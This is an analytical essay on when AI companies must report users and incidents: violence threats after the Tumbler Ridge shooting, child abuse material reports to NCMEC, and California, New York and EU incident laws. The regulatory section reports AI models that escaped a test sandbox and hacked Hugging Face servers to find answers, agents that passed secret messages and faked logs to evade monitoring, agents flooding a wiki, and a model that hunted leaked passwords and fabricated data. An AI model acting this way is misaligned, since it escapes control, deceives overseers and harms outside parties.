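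The province's claim of "negligent undertaking" avoids some of these difficulties. It argues that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting and reporting threats and then did it carelessly. The province would have to show that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI to do the job, which could be hard. If it won on this ground, other companies might avoid making such commitments. The province also alleges that OpenAI negligently supplied ChatGPT to a user it had already banned, and that it aided the shooting. The aiding claim would require proof of what the company knew and intended.

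No court has applied Tarasoff's duty to an AI company. By Sharma's count, British Columbia's suit was the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against OpenAI in that court, after seven in April and 30 at the start of September. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people present at the shooting, including students, filed the 30 September cases. When British Columbia filed, OpenAI hadn't answered the substance of any of them, and it argued that the cases should be heard in British Columbia.

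The province faces an extra obstacle because it wants to recover public spending, such as the cost of policing, health care and a new school. It passed laws for that purpose before suing tobacco and opioid companies, but this time it relies on California's judge-made law. It calls the costs "extraordinary", probably because it expects OpenAI to argue that governments can't sue for the cost of ordinary public services. Lee's *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* also describes the legal theory as new and the obstacles as real.

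Even a narrow win for the province could affect other companies, because it also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. In the meantime, companies should write down their reasons whenever they decide against a referral to the police. They may have to defend the decision years later, and notes made at the time will be more convincing than an explanation put together afterward.

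### Europe's duty to report and Canada's bill

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to report information that makes them suspect a crime involving a threat to somebody's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The service must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't identify the country, it must inform the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, or both.

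The article does not require a threat to be imminent, and its threshold of "suspicion" is lower than OpenAI's "credible". An account like the one in Tumbler Ridge might well have met it. But the duty covers ChatGPT's private chats only if storing them makes OpenAI a hosting service, which lawyers dispute. It also applies only to what a company already knows, since Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. If a reviewer reads the novelist's nine chapters and is no longer suspicious, the company has no duty to report the novelist.

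The US Stored Communications Act generally stops online services from giving the contents of private messages to the government. It allows but doesn't require disclosure when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Courts haven't settled how the Act applies to chatbots. A cautious lawyer will assume that it does, which may partly explain why OpenAI's criteria still include the word "imminent".

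Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) describes a bill that would enact a Digital Safety Act and set up a Digital Safety Commission. The bill was still before Parliament on 19 October 2026, when the government tabled its statement on how the bill might affect constitutional rights, including freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches.

The bill doesn't yet require anyone to report anything, and passing it now couldn't make OpenAI's conduct in June 2025 a breach of it. A new regulator might not settle when to call the police, either. A company could satisfy a commission that its procedures are sound and still have to decide alone what to do about one user. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants national standards with "clear reporting thresholds", and it will be worth checking whether the final Act specifies how serious a threat must be, how sure the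 company must be, how quickly it must act, and whether the report goes to the police or the commission.

### What can go wrong when a company calls the police

A low threshold for telling the police may silence people who would benefit from talking. Someone who fantasises about hurting his boss might calm down after an hour with a chatbot, or follow its suggestion to see a doctor. If he thinks the police may read the conversation, he may keep the fantasy to himself. Fear of surveillance may deter people even from looking something up. Penney (2016) found in *Chilling Effects* that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013.

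Therapy offers more direct evidence. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared US states that imposed a Tarasoff-style duty to warn at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The effect seems surprisingly large for laws that directly affect so few people, and the states may have differed in other ways, so the 5% estimate is weak evidence. But the study is still a good reason not to assume that more warnings always mean fewer deaths.

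But referrals are rare, and companies can explain when they make them. More than 200 in a quarter is at most about one for every million users. If chatbot users respond as the Californian students did to their doctors' promises, a clear public threshold will frighten fewer people than a vague one, so companies have a good reason to publish theirs.

A police visit can be lethal. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch at his front door after a stranger falsely reported a hostage-taking at his address. A chatbot company could make a similar false report in good faith, and a malicious person could cause one by typing threats into somebody else's open account. The company can't control how officers behave when they arrive, but it can lower the risk by telling the police plainly what it doesn't know and by using a non-emergency contact unless the danger is immediate.

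The danger also won't fall equally on everyone. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that language models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when self-identified African Americans wrote them. A violence classifier with the same fault would send more Black users' conversations to reviewers, and some of those users live where a police visit is already more dangerous for them. Human reviewers can correct part of this if they understand slang and song lyrics. Companies can test for this bias without knowing anyone's race by running the same threat through the classifier in several dialects.

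In a repressive state, the police may be the greater danger. In 2005, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his account. Yahoo was answering a demand, but a company that volunteers information has even less excuse. A government that calls protest "terrorism" would welcome referrals about it. A company also has little say over where information goes after a referral. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI gave the information to one country's police, and another country's authorities used it.

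Refusing all referrals in such countries would abandon people who need protection, such as a woman whose husband is describing how he will kill her. The company could limit referrals to specific threats against people's lives, exclude anything connected with politics, religion or sexuality unless someone is in immediate danger, and have someone who knows the country approve each referral.

The last objection comes from civil libertarians, who worry that reporting lets the state get around the warrant requirement for searches. The US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, so the police can use what OpenAI finds without having needed a warrant to look for it. But if a law made AI companies scan conversations for threats, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the state and ask the court to exclude the evidence. In *Skinner v. Railway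 Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required some of them and encouraged the rest.

A duty to report what a company already knows is much safer in this respect than a duty to search. The EU made this distinction in Articles 8 and 18, and Canada could do the same.

### Where to set the threshold

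The table compares what would probably have happened with the Tumbler Ridge account and with the novelist under three possible thresholds. "Chapters missing" refers to the case in which the novelist kept her manuscript in a word processor.

| Threshold | The account in June 2025 | Novelist, chapters visible | Novelist, chapters missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent and credible, with a stated target, means and time | No referral | No referral | Close to one, since only the date is missing |
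| Credible, even with no stated target, means or time | OpenAI says it would refer | No referral | Referral only if something else suggests danger |
| Any serious threat | Referral | Probably none | Probably a referral |

The strictest threshold works poorly for fiction. A thriller writer has to decide where the attack happens, what weapon the character carries and when he arrives for the plot to work. A real attacker may tell the chatbot none of this. A reviewer who checks for a target, means and time could therefore come closer to reporting the writer than the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

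The billion-user example gives a rough idea of the trade-offs at the other thresholds. After the first human review, 72 real planners and 500 innocent users remained, and a deeper investigation reduced these to 65 planners and 50 innocent users. A company that reported any serious threat might refer everyone who remained after the first review. It would reach 7 more planners than a company that investigated further, but would send the police to 450 more innocent people, or about 64 for each extra planner.

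Now suppose that only 20 of the 65 planners mention a target, a means and a time, along with 25 of the 50 innocent users. A company that required those details before telling the police would spare 25 innocent people a visit but miss 45 planners. Unless police visits are extraordinarily dangerous, missing those planners would do far more harm than sparing the innocent users would prevent. The numbers are invented, but the middle threshold is the best choice as long as real planners are often vague and a deeper investigation clears most innocent users.

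The company should refer a user to the police when trained reviewers, after a full investigation, believe that the user probably intends to kill or seriously injure someone, even if nobody knows whom, how or when. It can accept less certainty when an attack may be hours away. If the danger seems real but distant, a US company should first ask its lawyers whether the emergency exception applies. The company should also keep watching for new accounts by the same user, which OpenAI's system failed to catch in this case.

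The referral should give the police enough to judge the threat for themselves:

> We are reporting a possible threat to life. Between 1 and 3 December, a user asked our chatbot how to get a weapon past the door staff at a concert hall and how soon the police would arrive. We have found no date for an attack and no evidence that the user owns a weapon. Two reviewers read the conversations, which we attach in full, including the chatbot's answers. The questions could be research for fiction, and someone other than the account holder may have asked them. You can reach the reviewers on this number at any hour, and we would like to know what you find.

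Writing the referral also helps reviewers check whether they should send it. If they have to write that the user's questions could be research for fiction, and nothing else in the account suggests otherwise, they should ask the user what she is working on before they call anyone.

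## Reports of child sexual abuse material

No law clearly required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025. If the same user had uploaded a sexual image of a child, OpenAI would have had to report it promptly to one named organisation. The current US statute dates from 2008, so there is plenty of evidence on what happens when companies must report individual cases to an outside body.

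### What US law requires

Once a company gains "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual abuse material, it must send a report to the CyberTipline, the reporting system of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, the duty also covers child sex trafficking and enticing a child into sexual activity, both of which Congress added in 2024. If a company learns that somebody may be planning an offence involving such material, it can report that but doesn't have to.

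The material must be visual, so a scene of abuse in the novelist's next book wouldn't count, although a classifier might well flag it.

The law doesn't require companies to look for the material. This avoids the warrant problem that compulsory scanning for threats would raise, but even voluntary scanning can lead to legal challenges. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four images that matched known ones, but nobody at Google had opened them. A federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant before they looked. Other appeals courts have been more lenient, but having a person at the company check the file first may save the police from needing a warrant, as well as catching mistakes.

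The statute lists what a company can include in a report at its "sole discretion": who the user appears to be, where they are, when and how they uploaded the file, the file itself and the complete communication around it. A report can therefore satisfy the law without identifying the user or their location.

After reporting, the company must preserve the report's contents for a year, along with related files that might give context. Before 2024, the period was 90 days. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. For smaller companies, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the maximum for a first failure used to be $150,000 for companies of any size.

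NCMEC reviews the reports, tries to work out where each offence happened and makes every report available to the police. Shehan (2026), in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, describes a fast response in February 2026, when NCMEC received images of the abuse of an infant boy and judged that they were new. Its staff used data embedded in the files to find a likely address in Louisiana. State investigators identified the boy and arrested a suspect within five hours of hearing from NCMEC.

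The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 provides for companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency, a police body, unless they have already reported it abroad. It also lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a company to use approved technology to find such material. The US statute contains no such power. Parliament wrote the act mainly for services where users see one another's content, so a private chatbot may fall outside the reporting duty.

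The EU has no clearing house of its own, though the European Commission proposed one in 2022. Under Article 18 of the DSA, companies report directly to the authorities of the country concerned. In practice, European police get many of their leads from NCMEC, because American companies report users all over the world to it.

### Why OpenAI's count rose from 947 to 126,597

Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives OpenAI's figures for early 2024, and OpenAI has published the later ones.

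| First half of | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Reports rose 79-fold in the first year, while pieces of content rose 23-fold, so the average report contained fewer pieces. At the earlier average of 3.4 pieces per report, OpenAI would have sent about 21,700 reports in the first half of 2025. Reports and pieces of content both grew by 69% the next year, so the average barely changed.

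The rest of the first jump probably has several causes. OpenAI told WIRED in 2025 that it had expanded its capacity to review cases, that more of its products accepted images, and that more people were using them. OpenAI reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads, so a user can add to the count even when ChatGPT refuses. A company that searches more thoroughly will find more cases, so these figures can't separate better detection from more abuse.

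The figures also can't be read as a number of offenders, because OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or one file, and it counts follow-up reports on the worst cases. Other companies' figures give a rough idea of how many reports there are per person. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sent over 135,000 reports in 2025. Fernández (2026), the company's head of government affairs for the Americas, wrote that when xAI resubmitted its reports with better information, they covered 28,255 users. If those were nearly all of the year's reports, that is about five per user. Amazon reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts on its photo storage service, or about seven per account. At five to seven reports per person, OpenAI's latest figure would mean roughly 18,000 to 25,000 people, though OpenAI may package its reports differently.

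The latest counts for some other AI providers cover different periods:

| Provider | Period | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1 January to 22 April 2026 | Over 127,000 |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | 15,079 |
| Amazon AI Services | 2025 | 1,098,047, of which Amazon later withdrew all but 4,376 |
| Invoke AI (image generation) | 2025 | 2,838 |

This table is a poor basis for ranking the companies by safety, because xAI may have more abusive users than Anthropic, generate more images, or file one report per picture.

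### A million reports nobody could use

Amazon scanned public web data for known abuse images before training its AI models on it, and reported every match automatically. Amazon (2026) told the Senate that people later reviewed the 1,098,047 matches and found that 99.60% were false positives.

A match with a known illegal image is normally strong evidence, but that depends on how close the match has to be. Some fingerprinting systems accept near matches so that they can recognise an image after someone has cropped or resized it. Amazon set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. It scanned billions of items and wrongly flagged at most about one in 1,800, but abuse material was so rare in the data that nearly all the matches were wrong, as in the billion-user example.

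These reports named no suspect and were useless to the police because no user had uploaded the files to Amazon. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* includes the company's defence that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports wouldn't be actionable.

These reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the New York Times reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images in July 2025, based on 485,000 reports in six months. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, none of which involved an AI-generated image. For 2025, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 1.5 million AI-related reports. About 182,000 of those concerned users who possessed AI-made abuse images, tried to make them or fed existing abuse files into an AI system.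 Another 133,000 contained too little information to tell what the AI had been used for.

### The burden on the police

Amazon was an extreme case of a common problem. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and more than 10% of those from companies didn't contain enough information to show where the offence had happened. NCMEC can make such a report available to federal agencies but can't send it to the right local force. It lists some companies, including xAI, Invoke AI and the company behind Character.AI, as having this problem in more than half their reports.

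NCMEC marked about 53,000 of the year's reports, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Empty and duplicate reports make these harder to find. About 1.9 million reports were traced to individual US states. The country has 61 regional task forces for internet crimes against children, so an even split would give each about 31,000 reports a year, or 85 a day.

Police often rate the reports poorly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies. When police gave feedback on Snapchat's reports, they rated over 80% as impossible to act on. More than 90% of xAI's reports were unusable at first because they contained so little information about the user. Meta objected that NCMEC had ignored more than 100 technical improvements to its reporting.

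The companies can fix much of this quickly when pressed. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to all eight in April 2026. By August, NCMEC considered their reporting "significantly improved", according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them, and xAI now includes the prompt in its reports when a user has generated an image. The statute required none of these changes, so the companies could reverse them.

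OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends having a person review material before it is reported, including enough of the chat to establish its meaning, and sending one bundled report for each user or incident instead of one for every file. This is good advice, but OpenAI's figures suggest that it wasn't yet bundling its own reports in the first half of 2026, when it reported almost exactly one piece of content per report.

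### When the person reported is innocent

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, so he took some on his phone, which copied them to his Google account. Two days later, Google closed the account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in 2022, calling him Mark.

Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. He lost his email, photographs and phone number, all of which he had through Google. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including his searches and location history, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to reach Mark, but his phone number and email no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report and still didn't get his account back. Hill found a second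 father, in Houston, who had photographed his son for a doctor. The police cleared him too, and he also lost his account.

Nobody knows how many such cases there are, but figures from Ireland suggest they aren't isolated. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2022 that the Irish police had received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. The police confirmed abuse material in 852 of them and classed 471 as false positives, including pictures of children playing on a beach. The police kept data on the people they had cleared.

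Matching against known images wouldn't have flagged Mark's photographs, because they were new. Google also uses a classifier that looks for abuse images nobody has seen before. The classifier can find a child who is being abused now, as in Louisiana, but it will also flag innocent photographs of children with rashes or in the bath.

Parents can now send the same photograph to a chatbot and ask what the rash is. Reviewers at an AI company have one advantage over Google's, because the parent's question comes with the picture. An abuser could type a medical question as cover, so the question doesn't prove innocence, but it is the best evidence of it, and a company that shows its reviewers only the image withholds that evidence from them.

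The statute doesn't require a company to tell users that it has reported them. Unlike the rules for American banks, it doesn't expressly forbid this either. But the company may share the information in a report only with recipients the statute lists, and the user isn't one of them, so a cautious lawyer will advise against discussing the report at all. The company can still tell the user that it closed the account under its rule on child sexual abuse.

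A banned user can then appeal to the company, but only about the account. The statute gives the user no way to contest the report and does not require the company to correct a report it no longer believes. Amazon's million retractions show that corrections are possible. A company that restores an account on appeal should tell NCMEC the same day and ask it to inform any police force that has the case.

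### Would this work for threats of violence?

Companies can report abuse images case by case largely because the image itself is illegal. A reviewer can usually decide by looking at it, without working out what the user intends to do next, though Mark's case shows that context sometimes matters. A reviewer could not decide the novelist's case from her question about the door staff alone.

Companies can also share the work of identifying abuse images. NCMEC's analysts look at a file at least three times before adding its fingerprint to a list, and by the end of 2025 they had shared 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies. A similar list of known threats would not be useful, because the next attacker will use different words.

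Even the US statute requires companies to report only apparent offences and lets them choose whether to report planned ones. Nearly every threat of violence concerns a planned offence.

In 2024, Congress added a duty to report trafficking and enticement, where the evidence is often a conversation. That duty is the best guide to what a duty to report threats would do. Companies sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to Shehan. The additional reports exposed real crimes. But NCMEC also found problems with quality and consistency in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, and the police couldn't pursue many of them.

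The fines make this worse because a company can be fined $850,000 for knowingly withholding a report but faces no fine for sending a useless one. Under a similar law on violence, the company in the billion-user example would be tempted to skip the deeper investigation and refer everyone left after the first review, even though most of them would be innocent.

A system for reporting threats could copy a central clearing house more easily than a legal definition. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had to promise to build its own contacts with the Canadian police, while a company reporting an abuse image can leave NCMEC to find the right force. A similar body for threats could accept voluntary reports, require both sides of the conversation, combine reports about the same person from several companies and pass on corrections. It would also hold sensitive files on many people who had done nothing wrong,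 so it would need a short deadline for deleting the files of people it cleared. Its staff would read far more of these cases than any one company's reviewers, and would presumably soon learn to check whether the user was writing fiction.

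## Telling regulators: when a flag becomes a reportable incident

The regulators who oversee AI companies mostly want to know whether a company's models and safeguards are failing, whereas a clearing house for threats would deal with individual suspects. A single suspicious conversation seldom shows such a failure, so regulators ask for prompt reports of serious incidents and for yearly totals.

The threshold for a serious incident is higher than most people would guess. The novelist's flag falls far below it, whether or not the reviewer finds her chapters. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting was probably too small to be reportable under California's incident law, which had taken effect about six weeks earlier. The attacker killed eight people, while the law mainly covers disasters that hurt more than 50 people and models that escape their makers' control.

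### What California counts as an incident

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute recognises four kinds:

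- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

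"Catastrophic" means that a model materially contributes, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The statute requires all frontier developers to report but fines only large ones, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million per violation. An analysis by the California State Assembly also applies the reporting deadlines to frontier developers in general, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) mentions only large ones.

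The report can be short. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the conversation or the user's name. The state can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. The public will get only an annual summary with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027.

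### The hack that didn't count

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

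KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law didn't cover the hack because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophe, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

The exclusion looks narrower than that. It covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. It is debatable whether this also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But METR's report came out in late August, after the hearing, so the state had good reason to reconsider the question.

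Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53, including monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation. In November, the state published recommendations that would expand incident reporting and let officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents these as proposals, so companies don't have to follow them yet.

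### New York gives companies 72 hours

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and must contain the same four items.

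The biggest difference for an incident team is the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives it as 72 hours. When Hochul first signed the act in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred. Under the bill the legislature had passed that June, they could also start when the company knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. A company should plan around the earlier moment, because saying it was still determining whether there had been an incident will sound weak if its reviewers had known for a week.

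The insurance publisher IRMI explains that only the state attorney general can sue under the act, so a victim can't use it to claim damages over a late report. New York's public records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and details that could endanger someone's life.

More states may set their own deadlines. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that SB 53 has already inspired a similar framework in Illinois. To avoid writing a different report for every state, companies would do well to prepare one that contains the four items and send it by the shortest deadline.

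### Europe's deadlines depend on the harm

The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for the makers of powerful general-purpose models and the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

Article 55 sets the duty for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their makers must report serious incidents and possible fixes "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads, even indirectly, to one or more deaths, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

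The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, puts numbers on "undue delay". The first report is due after the company learns that its model was involved:

- within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- within 10 days for a death;
- within 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

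The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Officials must keep trade secrets and other confidential information to themselves. The code is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed it still has to satisfy Article 55.

The scope of Article 55 is less clear. For example, the code has a deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but the act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. The act also defines incidents in terms of AI "systems", while Article 55 is about models, so it's arguable whether a model's escape from an internal test counts. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes gaps in reporting at least partly to such uncertainty. OpenAI didn't report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and hasn't said whether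 it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. The deadline is generally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The maker can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it can't alter the system in a way that might hide the cause. Because of the Digital Omnibus, companies won't have to file these reports until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and most chatbots won't be high-risk systems even then.

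### Does federal law override the states?

Only Congress or a court could remove the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and neither had done so by mid-November 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules and promised to keep supporting state laws "until Congress acts".

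Both states have prepared for a federal system. California's emergency office can designate federal rules that are at least as strict, which companies could then follow instead. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments, so it doesn't replace either law. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, calls it a "self-regulatory safety framework". The deadlines Reuters reported on 3 December are for creating internal safety teams, hiring outside auditors and setting minimum standards for internal controls, not for telling anyone about an incident. The auditors might still help, since an engineer who wants to keep an incident quiet would have to hide it from them too.

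### Yearly totals

SB 243 requires companion-chatbot operators to report their yearly count of crisis referrals to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report covers the previous calendar year and must also describe how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. It can't include personal information, and the office will publish the data. The first reports, due from July 2027, should cover 2026, so an operator that hasn't been counting referrals is already missing data it will need.

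The companion app behind Robin has 40,000 users. If they resembled ChatGPT's users, about 60 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, or roughly 3,100 cases a year. An app that showed a crisis line once in each case would report 3,100 referrals. One that used a very sensitive check, as an app with five staff probably should, might show the crisis line ten times as often and report 31,000. A journalist comparing the two figures could easily conclude that the more careful app was more dangerous. Operators should publish the number of different users they referred and explain what triggers a referral, even though the law doesn't require either.

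SB 53 similarly requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The EU's Digital Services Act requires public totals on content moderation, but these have so far shown little about error rates.

| Rule and who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police and similar authorities for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from public records requests |
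| RAISE Act, from January 2027: frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Agencies can withhold trade secrets and dangerous details |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code: makers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | Officials must protect confidential information |
| AI Act, Article 73, from December 2027: makers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Officials must protect confidential information |
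| SB 243, from July 2027: companion chatbot operators | None, since it is an annual total | Once a year | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Published without personal information |

The writing app isn't in this table because its developer neither trains models nor runs a companion chatbot. If a user of the app came to serious harm, the model's maker might have to report it, but might never find out unless the developer told them.

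### What OpenAI promises to disclose

On 4 September 2026, researchers published a report on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in a decade and then roughly 17,000 posts from OpenAI's agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had never disclosed the episode and promised rules for future disclosures.

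OpenAI published them on 16 September, along with six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the process in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which often involve other companies, have no fixed deadline. OpenAI may publish an early notice while it investigates, but it can delay details for security or legal reasons. Employees who think the company is wrongly keeping a case quiet can take it to senior leadership.

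These deadlines are short, and the reports are public, unlike California's. But the six-day track applies only once somebody decides that a case is ready, which could take a long time. OpenAI's page, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, describes the six incidents as behaviour observed in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, about 11 months before publication. Perhaps OpenAI didn't notice it until later, in which case detection caused more delay than the paperwork.

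The framework also covers only misalignment, meaning models that behave in ways their developer didn't intend. In one of the six, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to other services and then made up earnings data. Talking a model into helping with a weapon is misuse, and OpenAI hasn't set itself a public deadline for those cases.

### A weapon flag, day by day

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027, a reviewer at a large Californian provider looks at an account that has been flagged nine times. Over the past week, a man in Antwerp has been trying to make a chemical weapon, and the model has solved several problems that had stopped him, giving him help that was not available in a textbook. The provider has signed the EU code, and all three laws cover its model.

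None of the three clearly requires a report that day. Expert-level help with a chemical weapon is the first item on California's list of catastrophic risks, but it counts as an incident only if it causes harm, and so far nobody has been hurt. New York follows California closely. The European rules also depend on harm, and there has been no death, injury or damage. California's 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, since it covers only critical safety incidents. The only legal duty that might start on day 0 is to tell the Belgian police promptly under the Digital Services Act, if that act covers private chats.

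The provider should call the police at once in any case. Suppose it does, but they can't find him.

| Date | What the provider learns | Clock that starts | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January (day 0) | The model gave real help, and nobody is hurt | None under the incident laws | |
| 14 January (day 3) | The man's experiment has seriously injured his flatmate | EU code, 15 days | 29 January |
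| 20 January (day 9) | He has attacked a station, killing two people and seriously injuring 60, and has more of the chemical | California, 24 hours | 21 January |
| | | New York, 72 hours | 23 January |
| | | EU code, 10 days for a death | 30 January |
| | | California, 15 days | 4 February |

The flatmate's injury triggers a reporting deadline in Europe but probably not in California, where harm to one person doesn't count as a catastrophe. The New York deadline falls on a Saturday, so someone has to be available to file at the weekend.

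The provider would be unwise to wait for any of these dates. California's reporting system is open to developers and members of the public, so a company can send a voluntary report on day 0:

> On 11 January 2027, we confirmed that our model had given one user expert-level help towards making a chemical weapon. We know of no injuries, so we are reporting this voluntarily. Our classifier flagged nine messages between 4 and 10 January, but the model answered most of them. We have closed the account, told the police and kept the records. We are checking whether the same method worked for anyone else. The incident did not involve our internal use of the model. We can explain the method to a cleared official in person.

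The report names neither the user nor the technique, so a leak would do limited damage. The third sentence is embarrassing, but it is the one the regulator most needs, because it shows that the classifier detected the danger and the system still let the answers through.

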